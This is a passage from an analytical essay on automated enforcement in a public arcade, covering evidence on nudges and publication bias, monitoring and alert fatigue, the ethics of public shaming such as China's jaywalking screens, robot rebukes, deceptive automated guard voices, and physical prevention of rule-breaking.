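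They also found signs of publication bias, the tendency for studies with positive results to be published more often than others. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, as would happen if small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalyzed the data with a method that averages over several models of this bias, giving more weight to those that fit the data better.

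| Type of nudge | Example | d before correction | d after correction | d after correction, using only each study's most precise result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information | Showing a household its neighbors' energy use | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure | Preselecting an option | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance | Sending a reminder | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

This weakens the case for smoking prompts, which would count as information or assistance. For assistance, the data are about nine times as likely if the average effect is zero than if it isn't. For nudges as a whole, the data are about equally likely either way, so the title's "no evidence" does not prove that nudges fail. Maier and colleagues also found that effects differed between studies in almost every category, so some nudges may work even if the average one doesn't.

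Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) uses that variation to defend nudging. It argues that the corrected average is close to zero because the models assume that effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Since 91% of the published effects are positive, such a model implies that many studies with negative effects went unpublished, but those studies may never have existed. The published results would look much the same if most nudges did very little and a few did a lot. Using only the positive results, Replication Index estimates an average of d = 0.37 after its own correction, with a wide margin of error (0.14 to 0.60).

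The point about symmetry is sound and makes the corrected averages less certain than they look. But an average of positive effects is of little use to an operator, who can't know in advance whether its nudge will help. That average will also be above zero whenever effects vary. If the true effects followed a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the positive half would average 0.4, even though a nudge picked at random would be as likely to do harm as good.

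Later work hasn't settled the matter. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses covering more than 1,600 studies. The average effect was small before correction for publication bias and indistinguishable from zero afterward. Most of the meta-analyses were of low or critically low quality, and the synthesis found no reliable way to tell which nudges work. In *Meaningless Means #2*, Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) object to all averages of this kind because the results being averaged can't be meaningfully compared.

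Government-run trials are more useful for planning because they leave less room for unpublished failures. For *RCTs to Scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos obtained the records of every trial by two large American "nudge units", which test nudges for government agencies. They compared 126 randomized trials from these records, involving 23 million people, with trials published in academic journals. The average nudge raised the share of people who took the intended action by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

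DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. In their 2020 working paper, they report that the typical nudge in a journal reached 484 people, compared with 10,006 for the nudge units. They estimated that a trial without a significant result had about a one in ten chance of being published. The nudges also differed. Government agencies mostly sent letters and emails, while academics more often dealt with people face to face or redesigned the choice itself.

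Even 1.4 points may be a slight overestimate. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, found statistical signs that negative results were missing from the nudge units' data too. A team can list every trial and still choose which outcomes to report. Maier and colleagues checked 32 analysis plans from one of the units and found that 28 did not specify a sample size. They call their evidence suggestive, not conclusive. For an agency that is sending a letter anyway, 1.4 points can still be a bargain because better wording costs almost nothing, but a network of cameras costs much more.

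### Evidence from hospitals and vehicles

*Emotion Beyond Bias* suggests classifying nudges by whether the behavior lasts without further effort or has to be repeated despite competing demands. Nobody has tested whether this distinction predicts which nudges work, but it matters for ambient systems because they mostly deal with repeated behavior, whereas a letter usually prompts a single action.

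*Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) examines a system for monitoring hand-washing in hospitals. Caregivers wore radio badges, and sensors recorded whether they used the soap or sanitizer dispensers. Managers could see each person's record. The data covered more than 20 million occasions for washing hands in 71 units at 42 hospitals over three and a half years. The units switched the system on at different times, which helped to separate its effect from general trends.

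Hand-washing rose sharply at first and, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*, kept rising until the twentieth month. It then fell, and after three years it was back to its first-month level, still well above where it had been before the system was introduced. Units where hand-washing was already more common improved the most. RFID Journal's *Researchers Say RFID-Related Process Improvements Require Managerial Commitment* (2016) reports average compliance of about 55% while the system was running.

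Several units later stopped monitoring individuals, usually because the money had run out, but kept counting how often people used the dispensers. RFID Journal reports that compliance in these hospitals had been about 46% before monitoring began and fell to about 44% after it ended. Staats and colleagues think that monitoring may have replaced the caregivers' own reasons for washing their hands, leaving them less motivated afterward than before it began. Staff may also have concluded that their managers no longer cared. The hospitals decided when to stop, so other changes at the time could have contributed to the decline.

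The loss after removal was much smaller than the gain. If compliance rose by nine points for a year and then stayed two points below its old level, the loss would take four and a half years to cancel out the benefit. A short program could therefore still be worthwhile, but the operator should keep measuring compliance after it ends.

These results probably overstate what a prompt could do in an arcade. The badges identified employees to managers who could reward or discipline them, and nobody has such power over a passing shopper.

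In-vehicle alerts are a closer comparison because they go directly to the driver whose behavior triggered them. In *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors in commercial drivers* (2017), Jennifer Bell and colleagues followed 315 commercial vehicles for about two years. In one period, a light in the cab came on after harsh maneuvers. Risky driving did not fall significantly more than in a control group. In another period, supervisors also reviewed videos of the incidents with the drivers and coached them, and risky driving fell significantly more than in the control group or with the lights alone.

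Michael Fitzharris and colleagues got a much better result from alerts in another 2017 study, *The relative importance of real-time in-cab and external feedback in managing fatigue in real-world commercial transport operations*. A camera monitored truck drivers for signs of drowsiness. Compared with periods when the system gave no alerts, alerts in the cab reduced the number of fatigue events by 66%, and alerting the company as well reduced it by about 95%. One of the researchers worked for the company that made the system, so the results call for some caution.

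In an earlier American trial, the *Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems* field test, James Sayer and colleagues (2011) lent 16 cars to 108 drivers for 40 days each. The warnings were off for the first 12 days and on for the next 28. Drivers drifted out of their lanes 14.6 times per 100 miles without the warnings and 7.6 times with them.

The most plausible explanation for the difference is that almost nobody wants to fall asleep at the wheel or drift out of a lane. Those drivers learned something from the alert that they wanted to know and hadn't noticed. A driver who brakes harshly may be in a hurry and already know how he is driving, so he learns nothing from a light. If that is right, a smoking prompt should work on people who missed the sign at the entrance but have little effect on those who saw it and smoked anyway.

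### Why prompts wear off

People who get the same prompt repeatedly may stop noticing it (habituation), and those who get too many alerts may dismiss even the important ones (alert fatigue). People may also come to rely on the prompt instead of their own reasons for behaving well. An operator would need different data to detect each of these problems.

| Problem | General sign in the data | Sign in the arcade |
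|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The response weakens as people meet the same prompt again and again, and recovers after a break or a change | Fewer smokers react in the sixth month than in the first, until the operator redesigns the sign |
| Alert fatigue | The response weakens as the number of alerts rises, even for correct ones, and people switch alerts off | Smokers react less on days with many false alerts, and shop staff cover the sign near their door |
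| Loss of people's own motivation | After the prompt ends, behavior is worse than before it began | The hall had 20 smokers a day before the trial and has 23 after it |

In the hospital data, hand-washing improved for well over a year before it declined, which doesn't fit simple habituation. After monitoring ended, it fell below its original level, which suggests a loss of motivation that nobody could have seen while the system was running.

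Jessica Ancker and colleagues separated the first two problems in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (2017), which examined how primary care clinicians responded to reminders on their computers. With each additional reminder in the same patient visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one. But their response to a newly introduced alert did not decline over time. In that setting, the number of alerts mattered more than how long they had been in use.

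Drivers can often switch off an alert that annoys them. In *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies – Are they used?* (2018), Ian Reagan and colleagues looked at cars that owners had brought to dealerships for service. Front crash prevention systems were on in 93% of the cars that had them, but lane-keeping systems were on in only 51%. An operator can treat a switched-off alert as a complaint. Visitors to a public place can't switch off its alerts, so their annoyance is much easier to miss.

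### A prompt for the arcade's smokers

The operator should start with measures that need no detection, such as putting an ashtray beside the courtyard door and changing the entrance signs to show where people may smoke. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, which covers only randomized field trials, found that making an option more convenient or drawing attention to it changed behavior more than telling people what others do. For health behavior, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* found no effect from messages about other people's behavior after correcting for publication bias. The signs therefore don't need to say that most visitors don't smoke.

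If people still smoke in the hall, the operator could add a prompt that responds to detections. It has to be milder than a loudspeaker announcement, for a reason that comes from the earlier formula. That calculation gave a value of 3 to responding to a real smoker, and a value of 1 to the harm of a false alert. Suppose the 3 is really the value of getting a smoker to put the cigarette out. The benefit of a prompt is then 3 × e, where e is the share of smokers who stop because of it. With a precision of 48.7%, the prompt does more good than harm only if

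0.487 × 3e > 0.513 × H

which means that e must be greater than about 0.35 × H. When H is 1, as for an announcement that interrupts everyone in the hall, more than 35% of the smokers would have to stop because of the prompt. None of the evidence on nudges makes that likely for people who have already walked past a sign.

A silent sign would cause much less harm. When the software detects smoking, every no-smoking sign in the hall could light up for one minute with the words "No smoking in this hall. You can smoke in the courtyard." Smaller print would explain that the signs light up when a camera detects smoking. Because all the signs light up together, a false alert caused by one visitor's tremor affects everyone in the hall equally and doesn't single that visitor out. Someone with a severe tremor might still notice that the signs light up whenever they visit, so the operator should also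 light them at random times. If a false alert from the signs does a tenth as much harm as one from the announcement, the signs are worthwhile when more than about 3.5% of smokers stop because of them.

The software detects 19 real smokers a day. If the sign worked as well as the average nudge in the government trials, which had an effect of 1.4 points, one more smoker would stop about every four days. If it matched the nine-point improvement in the hospitals, one or two more would stop each day. The operator should treat the second figure as a maximum, because a hospital has much more power over its staff than the operator has over smokers, and it is quite possible that almost none would stop.

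The operator can test whether the signs work by leaving them dark after a randomly chosen half of detections and comparing how many smokers put out their cigarettes within a minute. If 20% would do so without a sign, then by the usual statistical standards the operator would need about five weeks to have a good chance of detecting an effect of nine percentage points, but almost four years for an effect of 1.4 points. The operator has no reason to run the longer trial, because an effect that small would not justify the signs.

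## Correcting or shaming people in front of others

Some of the arcade's smokers will ignore the lit signs, and the operator may then want to speak to them. A loudspeaker could play the message, "Please put out the cigarette. You can smoke in the courtyard." This is a correction because it tells the smoker what the rule requires. Adding "There are children here, you should know better" would make it a reproach because it also blames him. If the operator shows his face on the screen in the main hall, that is exposure.

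On the response ladder, a polite correction and a scolding both count as public correction because bystanders hear them. But a scolding needs more justification. To correct a smoker, the operator has to be right about what he is doing and entitled to set the rule. To scold him, the operator also has to know that he is at fault, and a camera can't distinguish a defiant smoker from a tourist who can't read the signs. Exposing him publicly needs the most justification, because it invites strangers to punish him and the operator can't control what they do.

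By the earlier calculation, a public correction requires a precision of 80%, but the better version of the arcade's software reaches only 48.7%. That rules out all of these responses to smoking for now. If later software reaches 80%, the operator will still have to decide whether to let it shame people who really are smoking.

### Whether shame is a fair punishment

In the 1990s some American judges made drunk drivers put stickers on their cars announcing the offense, and some cities published the names of men caught paying for sex. The legal scholar Dan Kahan defended such penalties in *What Do Alternative Sanctions Mean?* (1996). He argued that the public expects a punishment to condemn the crime, and that voters keep choosing prison because fines and community service don't clearly do that. He thought shaming would condemn offenders for less money than prison and keep some of them out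 of it.

That argument is serious when the alternative is jail, but it gives little support for using the screen in the arcade, where the alternative is a sign or a quiet word from a guard.

In *What's Really Wrong with Shaming Sanctions* (2006), Kahan withdrew his defense of shaming as a punishment. He had come to think that it favors some people's values over others'. People who value hierarchy and close communities tend to welcome shaming, while people who value equality or personal independence see it as an attack on their way of life. He thought a punishment should be acceptable to both groups.

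In *What Is Wrong with Inflicting Shame Sanctions?* (1998), another legal scholar, James Whitman, objected mainly that a state that shames offenders lets an unsupervised public carry out part of their punishment. A judge can set the date a prison sentence ends, but if a shopper photographs the arcade's screen and posts the picture online, the operator can't take it back, even if the system was wrong and the man was only holding a pen.

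In *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum distinguished guilt, which is about what a person did, from shame, which is about what sort of person they are. A state that shames a citizen marks him as a lesser person, which she thought incompatible with treating people as equals. She also warned that shaming tends to spread to people the majority already dislikes. An arcade that began by displaying smokers might soon display people who sleep in doorways.

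In *Crime, Shame and Reintegration* (1989), the criminologist John Braithwaite argues that shaming can do good if those who disapprove of the act make clear that they still accept the person. He contrasts this with shaming that stigmatizes people. Lawrence Sherman, Heather Strang and Daniel Woods tested a program built on this idea in Canberra, where they randomly assigned offenders to court or to a meeting with their families and, usually, their victims. In their 2000 report, offending by violent young people fell more after meetings than after court, by 38 offenses a year per 100 offenders. Among drunk drivers it rose slightly, by six, and for young thieves there was no difference. The meetings differed from court in many ways, so shame may not explain the good result.

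Braithwaite's theory depends on disapproval from people whom the offender cares about and will see again, which a loudspeaker can't provide. The arcade's system could thank the smoker for putting out his cigarette, but he has no relationship with the system that thanks could repair.

Paul Billingham and Tom Parr give public shaming a limited defense in *Enforcing Social Norms* (2020). They argue that it helps uphold valuable norms, but that it must be proportionate and necessary, respect privacy, avoid abuse and leave the person a way back into the community. They conclude that it often fails these tests. The screen fails the necessity test if nobody has tried speaking to the smoker in private. Public shaming would be easier to justify for a shop that keeps blocking a fire exit with boxes after several private warnings. If the operator posted the shop's name beside the exit, the notice would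 warn people of a real danger without showing anyone's face.

### How well exposure works, and how it feels

Exposing people's behavior to others can change it much more than the average nudge does. *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (2008), by Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer, reports an experiment conducted before Michigan's August 2006 primary election. About 80,000 households each received one of four letters, and about 100,000 others received none.

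| Letter | Turnout |
|---|---|
| None | 29.7% |
| Voting is a civic duty | 31.5% |
| Researchers are studying whether you vote | 32.2% |
| Your household's voting record | 34.5% |
| Your household's record and your neighbors' | 37.8% |

The last letter listed who on the street had voted in earlier elections and promised an updated list afterward. It raised turnout by 8.1 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for the average nudge in the government trials. But the letter that showed people only their own household's record raised turnout by 4.8 points, so more than half of the effect did not depend on telling the neighbors anything.

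The letters also gave people a fair chance to avoid embarrassment, because they arrived before the election and anyone worried about the next list could still vote. A screen that shows a smoker's face as soon as a camera detects a cigarette gives him no such chance. The letters relied on official records, which are much more accurate than the arcade's smoking detector.

Turnout doesn't show how the letters made people feel. In *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride* (2022), Luigi Butera, Robert Metcalfe, William Morrison and Dmitry Taubinsky tried to measure such feelings in money. Members of a YMCA, a chain of community gyms, could join a program that revealed each participant's attendance to the others. Members stated how much they would pay to reveal or hide their attendance for each number of visits they might make. The program raised attendance by about a fifth. The publicity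 benefited people who came often and hurt those who seldom came, and experiments with charitable work produced the same pattern.

The gym's program made some people proud and others ashamed. A screen that shows only offenders causes shame but no pride, because the 19,980 visitors who didn't smoke in the hall get no praise. A fine would also be less wasteful, because the money can pay for something useful, while what a person loses through humiliation doesn't go to anyone else.

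### The jaywalking screens

Chinese traffic police have publicly exposed jaywalkers on a large scale. According to Li's *Jaywalkers under surveillance in Shenzhen soon to be punished via text messages*, Shenzhen's police began showing photographs of jaywalkers on large screens at major intersections in April 2017. Several other cities did the same that spring. AFP's *China shames jaywalkers through facial recognition* (2017) describes the system in Jinan, which displayed a jaywalker's picture on a screen instantly. Within 20 minutes, the system matched the face with a police database and added details such as an ID number and home address. Offenders could then choose between a fine of about $3, a half-hour course on traffic rules and 20 minutes of helping a traffic officer.

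The legal penalty was tiny, and the exposure was probably the worst part of the punishment. In Fuzhou, the picture came down when the offender paid the fine, so the police were using shame to make people pay. Shanghai's police planned to publish the details of people who paid late, although a lawyer told Sixth Tone that no regulations provided for this (*Shanghai Traffic Violators Identified With Facial Recognition*). Jinan later began blurring the faces and hiding the middle digits of the ID numbers, according to Biometric Update's *Beijing unveils crosswalk with biometric facial recognition to catch jaywalkers*.

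Shenzhen's police counted 13,930 jaywalkers shown on the screen at one busy intersection in ten months, the South China Morning Post reported. Ningbo announced more than 7,800 cases at six intersections, including pedestrians and riders of bicycles and similar vehicles, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. These figures measure how much the police used the system. They don't show whether the screens deterred anyone, and a high count could as easily mean that they didn't.

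Police and suppliers have also reported very large declines. The Jinan figure comes from a police officer. Outriders' *China Is Using Facial Recognition To Catch Jaywalkers* takes a Shenzhen figure from Intellifusion, which supplied the system. *Attitudes toward Applying Facial Recognition Technology for Red-Light Running by E-Bikers* (2021), a survey from Fuzhou, repeats two more figures.

| Place | Before | After | Fall |
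|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan, one intersection | 200 cases a day | 20 a day | 90% |
| Shenzhen, Lianhua intersection | More than 1,000 a day | About 80 a day after four months | About 92% |
| Shenzhen, intersections | About 150 an hour | About 8 an hour within half a year | About 95% |
| Chongqing, Jiangbei district | 40% of people crossing | Less than 3% | More than 92% |

Declines this large are unlikely to be pure chance. But none of the figures includes a comparison site, and the police may have chosen crossings where jaywalking was at its worst and would have fallen anyway. Some people may have crossed farther down the road instead. Shenzhen also set traffic lights into the ground for people looking at their phones and installed barrier gates at a crossing, according to CGTN's *‘Electronic Police’ is on guard at Shenzhen’s crossings*.

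The Shenzhen numbers are also hard to reconcile. The police count of 13,930 averages about 46 people a day, but a crossing with 1,000 jaywalkers a day would have passed that total in two weeks. The figures may describe different crossings, or the screen may have shown only a fraction of the offenders.

Even if jaywalking did fall by 90%, nobody has separated the effect of the screen from that of the fine. A system that identified jaywalkers and privately fined them might have worked just as well. Cheng, Dong and Pang (2025), in *Automated Enforcement and Traffic Safety*, used a much better design to study traffic cameras in a large Chinese city. They compared intersections that got cameras at different times and found a lasting fall in accidents near cameras that used machine learning, which they attribute partly to better automatic detection of violations. The study didn't cover jaywalking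 or public screens, but it makes it more plausible that private fines would have worked as well.

The Fuzhou survey concludes that facial recognition significantly reduces red-light running, but it can't establish this because it only collected opinions from 258 electric bike users and 90 traffic police officers. The public's average rating of the technology's effects was 3.28 out of 5. The provincial traffic police paid for the research.

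In November 2018, Ningbo's facial recognition system mistook a bus advertisement showing Dong Mingzhu, who chaired the air-conditioner maker Gree, for a jaywalker. It also got her surname wrong, giving it as "Ju", as Biometric Update reported in *Facial recognition system in China mistakes bus ad for jaywalker*. The police deleted the picture and promised an upgrade, and Gree thanked them for their hard work, according to Li in *Facial recognition snares China’s air con queen Dong Mingzhu for jaywalking*.

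Dong was about the easiest victim to clear, because she was famous and her picture was plainly part of an advertisement. If only 1% of the people on the Shenzhen screen were there by mistake, it wrongly showed about 139 people as offenders, most of whom would have had no company or newspaper to speak for them.

In *AI Eyes on the Road*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 601 people in China, Europe and the United States about three kinds of traffic surveillance. The table shows average acceptance on a scale from 1 to 7, adjusted for age and gender.

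| Surveillance | China | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| People watch the cameras | 4.99 | 4.93 | 4.86 |
| AI analyzes the pictures | 5.04 | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| AI analyzes the pictures and screens show offenders' faces, names and IDs | 4.77 | 3.01 | 3.18 |

The screens got the lowest score everywhere, but the Chinese average was still on the accepting side of the scale. That fits Kahan's later view that people's reactions to shaming depend on their wider values. But Chinese respondents did not expect the screens to improve safety more than AI cameras alone. Wang and colleagues recruited people online and through other participants, so the samples may not represent their regions. The survey also can't show which part of the shaming system people disliked, because it presented facial recognition, personal details and public display together.

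### Whether a machine can blame anyone

A man who litters is in no position to scold others for littering, even if everything he says is true. He lacks what philosophers call standing to blame. They usually hold that people lose this standing by being hypocrites, sharing responsibility for the wrong, or interfering in what is none of their business.

A loudspeaker can't be a hypocrite about smoking, but blame also invites a reply. The person blamed can deny the charge, offer an excuse or demand an apology, and the accuser ought to take the answer seriously. A machine that can't regret a false accusation can't take part in that exchange. If anyone is blaming the smoker, it is the operator, so the operator's standing to blame matters. An arcade that rents space to a tobacconist, for example, should be careful about scolding customers for smoking.

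*Who is responsible?* (2025), a paper on robot errors, quotes the philosopher Dina Babushkina's view that robots have "quasi-responsibilities at best" and don't free humans from blame. Many people seem to agree. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, Starr, Malle and Williams (2021) told participants about an assistant who advised a repairman on whether to divert a runaway mine train, killing one miner to save four. Of the 370 people whose story featured a robot assistant, 38.9% rejected the idea that a robot can meaningfully be blamed.

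Starr and colleagues left those people out of the main analysis. The rest trusted the robot's competence about as much as a human's but trusted its morals less, rating them 3.66 on a scale from 0 to 7, compared with 4.55 for the human's. People who doubt a machine's morals may well resent a moral lecture from it, though a warning about a cigarette is very different from a dilemma about a runaway train.

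Zhu, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot*, make the best case for rebuking people. They cite experiments in which a person orders a robot to destroy a computer and the robot asks which of two computers the person means. After reading about or watching this exchange, people found the destruction more acceptable than before. A robot that politely goes along with a bad request can thus weaken people's moral standards, and Zhu and colleagues think it should sometimes rebuke the person instead.

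Their reasons come from early Confucian ethics, in which a person's duties depend on their roles. A good friend objects when people go wrong, rather than merely pleasing them. A rebuke can stir what the philosopher Mencius called the heart of shame, an inborn tendency that can grow into righteousness. In time people should learn to blame themselves without needing the robot. Elder (2023) notes in *Robots, Rebukes, and Relationships* that much English-language philosophy and psychology treats shame as largely destructive, whereas Confucian philosophy links it to moral growth.

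The Confucian account supports a rebuke only before the wrong is done, and only if it is likely to make the person reflect. In this account, obligations are stronger towards people one knows than towards strangers. Zhu and colleagues have in mind robots that work or live with someone for a long time, such as care robots, and they accept that a rebuke may be the wrong response even then.

Under these conditions, a companion robot in the care home might tell a resident who is about to shout at a cleaner that shouting would be unkind. The arcade's loudspeaker has no such relationship with a passing smoker, and it speaks after he has lit up. Its silence would not condone his smoking either, because he never asked for its help. The Confucian argument therefore gives the operator of a public place very little support, even if one accepts all of it.

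### Fitting the rebuke to the offense

People also judge a rebuke by whether it suits what the person did. For *Tact in Noncompliance*, Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) showed 58 online participants videos of a robot teaching two students to play Battleship. When one student left the room, the other asked the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money. The robot replied with a question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or with a rebuke that ended "It's wrong!" Every participant saw all four combinations of request and reply.

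Participants rated each reply's harshness from 0 to 100, with 50 as just right. For the hint, they found the question about right and the rebuke far too harsh. For the wallet, there was weak evidence that the rebuke was about right and the question too soft. The robot became clearly less likeable only when it rebuked the student who wanted a hint. Jackson and colleagues concluded that a robot should err on the side of mildness.

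That is sensible advice for the arcade, but the experiment gave the robot easier conditions than real life would. The student spoke to the robot first, the robot was never wrong about the request, and no crowd was listening. A stranger wrongly accused over a loudspeaker in front of forty people can object to the false accusation and the public embarrassment as well as the harsh tone.

Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, tried to express the balance as a formula. The value of a remark *A* is its moral value plus its social value:

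U(A) = U_moral(A) + U_social(A)

The moral value depends on whether the remark corrects people's ideas of how serious the offense is:

U_moral(A) = Σ ( |S_a − S_i| − |S_a − S_c| )

Here S_a is the real severity of the offense, S_i is the severity that observer *i* assumed before the remark, and S_c is the severity that the remark conveys. The sum runs over all observers, including the offender. The value is positive if people were further from the truth before the remark than the remark itself is. A second version subtracts an extra penalty, β|S_a − S_c|, for each observer when the remark misstates the severity. The social value is the cost to the offender's reputation:

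U_social(A) = −Σ ( I_i × F )

I_i is how much the offender cares what observer *i* thinks, and F is how badly the remark damages the offender's public image.

Suppose 40 people hear the arcade's loudspeaker. Smoking in the hall has a real severity of 3, everyone assumes it is 2, and I is 0.5 for each of them. A plain correction conveys 3 and has an F of 1. Its moral value is 40 × (1 − 0) = 40 and its social cost is 40 × 0.5 × 1 = 20, for a total of +20. A furious reproach conveys 7 and has an F of 4. Its moral value is 40 × (1 − 4) = −120 and its social cost is 40 × 0.5 × 4 = 80, for a total of −200. The formula correctly ranks the plain correction higher, because exaggerating an offense misleads people and humiliates the offender.

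The formula also has the strange implication that a system should wait for a bigger crowd, since the value of the plain correction would rise to +2,000 if 4,000 people heard it. Wen and Williams point out that embarrassment doesn't grow in proportion to the audience, since losing face before 112 people is hardly worse than before 102. But if the operator corrected only for that, embarrassment would grow more slowly than moral value, and the formula would favor a large audience even more. The moral value must level off too, because most shoppers have no intention of smoking in the hall and gain almost nothing from hearing that it is slightly worse than they thought.

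Wen and Williams discuss several other complications:

- **Observers differ.** Correcting the offender may matter more than correcting bystanders. Someone who has unknowingly done the same thing may feel embarrassed too.
- **Victims may not want a defender.** A robot that speaks up for them can make them look helpless and take away their chance to answer for themselves.
- **Some embarrassment may do good.** A victim may be glad to see someone challenge the offender, and a sharp rebuke may be easier to remember. But a robot that gave this too much weight might look for chances to shame people.
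- **Communities disagree about norms.** The formula takes the real severity as given, although people with different backgrounds would give different figures.

They also worry about robots "norm policing" and about police or governments misusing such tools. The formula also leaves out the possibility that the software has identified the wrong person or the wrong act. A false accusation does as much social harm as a correct one and gives every listener false information.

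These complications make the formula unsuitable for controlling a loudspeaker, but an operator can still use it to check a script. The script should convey how serious the offense is, and as few people as possible should hear it. For smoking, that means stating the rule once, without blame, through a small speaker near the smoker instead of one heard throughout the hall.

### A voice that passes for a guard

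The script also affects who people think is talking. In *Eliminate Trespassing with Targeted AI Deterrence*, LVT says its automated warnings create "the powerful illusion of a live guard". LVT argues that offenders have learned to ignore standard recordings because they assume nobody is watching, so its units use lifelike male and female voices. The company also says a personalized warning proves that someone is actively monitoring the site, but software can issue such a warning without a person watching.

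A bluff is easy to defend on a building site at three in the morning. A man cutting through the fence has no right to know how many guards are on duty, just as a burglar has no right to know that the family who left the lights on is on vacation. If the voice makes the man leave, he avoids arrest and nobody has to confront him in the dark.

The same bluff can be dangerous in a place that is open to the public. Suppose a man follows a woman through the arcade late in the evening. She hears a voice describe his jacket and tell him to move along. She believes a guard can see her, so she waits beside the loudspeaker. Otherwise, she might have run into a shop or called the police. She has done nothing to justify deceiving her, but the operator can't deceive only the trespassers.

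The deception may also stop working. LVT advertises that no human is involved, and people who learn this will have the same reason to ignore the lifelike voice as they had to ignore the recording. They may then ignore real guards too, which would be dangerous if a guard were telling them to leave because of a fire.

An honest voice might work nearly as well. *Eye image effect in the context of pedestrian safety*, a French questionnaire study, cites a meta-analysis of 15 experiments in which pictures of eyes reduced the risk of antisocial behavior by 35%. People know that a picture can't see them, so a reminder of being watched may affect them even when they know no one is there. The evidence is only suggestive, since most participants in the French study did not report feeling observed.

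No independent trial appears to have compared sites that have automated voice warnings with similar sites that don't. The nearest good evidence is about cameras. *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (2019), a review of 40 years of studies by Eric Piza and colleagues, found about 13% less crime in areas with cameras than in comparison areas. LVT offers customers a log of every warning and suggests using it to prove that their investment works. A log can show that the unit gave 300 warnings in a month, but not how many of the people warned would otherwise have committed a crime or how many were about to leave anyway.

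An operator could learn more by randomly alternating between silence, a voice that identifies itself as automated and a voice that sounds like a guard. If the automated voice worked as well as the guard's, the operator would have no reason to deceive anyone. Otherwise, the operator would know how much deterrence the deception added.

The law may settle part of the question. The European Union's AI Act requires AI systems that interact directly with people to be designed so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. It exempts some systems that the law authorizes to detect or prevent crime. A lawyer could also argue that a one-way announcement isn't an interaction.

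The arcade's operator doesn't need to wait for a court to decide. After closing time, the loudspeaker can say in a plainly synthetic voice, "This is an automated message. The arcade is closed. Please leave by the north door." The message should mention a guard only when one is on duty and can see the camera feed.

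## Physically preventing the behavior

A visitor who hears the arcade's closing message can ignore it and climb the stairs to the upper floor, but if the door there is locked, she can't get in, whatever she thinks of the rule. If she had left her insulin in the café, a system of fines would let her go in to get it and explain herself later to a guard or a judge. A locked door keeps her from getting the insulin, and because she hasn't broken the rule, nobody hears why she needed to go in.

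A lock also applies the rule exactly as somebody set it, including any mistakes. In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) imagine a robotic car that drives 15 miles per hour on a freeway because a repair crew forgot to take down an electronic construction sign. Most human drivers would see that the crew had gone home.

In *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, Rich (2013) uses the term "impossibility structures" for government measures that aim to make a crime practically impossible for everyone, rather than just forbidding it. A breath test built into every new car would qualify, but one that a court orders for a convicted drunk driver would not, because the conviction justifies that restriction. Private locks also fall outside the definition, but the arcade's operator still needs another justification for restricting visitors, since they haven't been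 convicted of anything.

### What people lose when they can't break a rule

Preventing a crime spares the would-be victim, and nobody has to investigate it or go to prison for it. Rich adds that prevention treats people alike, whereas police officers choose whom to stop.

Brownsword (2006), in *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?*, uses Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange* to present the case against making wrongdoing impossible. In the novel, the state conditions a violent teenager so that he can no longer do wrong, and the prison chaplain objects that the boy can no longer make a moral choice. Brownsword thinks it goes too far to prefer chosen wrongdoing to conditioned good behavior, since people have to be alive before they can lead moral lives. But he thinks it is better for people to do right for the right reason than because they have no alternative. In an ordinary legal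 system, citizens help decide what the rules are and then decide whether to follow them, and full technological control would take both decisions away.

Brownsword considers two compromises. The first is that the state uses technology only to catch offenders. But if detection were almost certain, people would obey out of fear, and catching a murderer doesn't save the victim. The second is that technology may make an act impossible only if the act seriously threatens people's basic interests. Brownsword doesn't settle on either. The second is more useful to an operator, since it rules out using locks and barriers against petty misconduct just because they are available.

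A single locked door hardly damages anyone's moral character, but the objection gains force as such controls spread. Rich warns that a society used to one successful measure may examine the next less carefully. He also objects to technology that works on people's minds, which a speed limiter does not do, since the driver can still want to go faster. According to Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times*, he accepts perfect prevention for strict-liability offenses, which require no guilty intention, but argues that for most crimes it threatens freedom of thought.

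Breaking a rule can also be a way to change it. Mildred and Richard Loving could challenge Virginia's ban on interracial marriage in the Supreme Court because the state had convicted them under it. Rich points out that prevention produces no trial and may leave people unaware that the government has removed an option. A visitor who finds a locked door in the arcade may likewise assume that it never opens. A sign should give the rule and a number to call so that visitors know they can dispute it.

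Hartzog and colleagues worry about laws whose drafters never expected perfect enforcement. In an earlier experiment, they found that an automated system could issue a typical driver more than 500 speeding tickets during a one-hour trip, on a commuting route with at most two police cars on any day. A compulsory speed limiter would have prevented all of those violations, but it would also have hidden the gap between the posted limits and how people drive, because drivers would have had no tickets to complain about.

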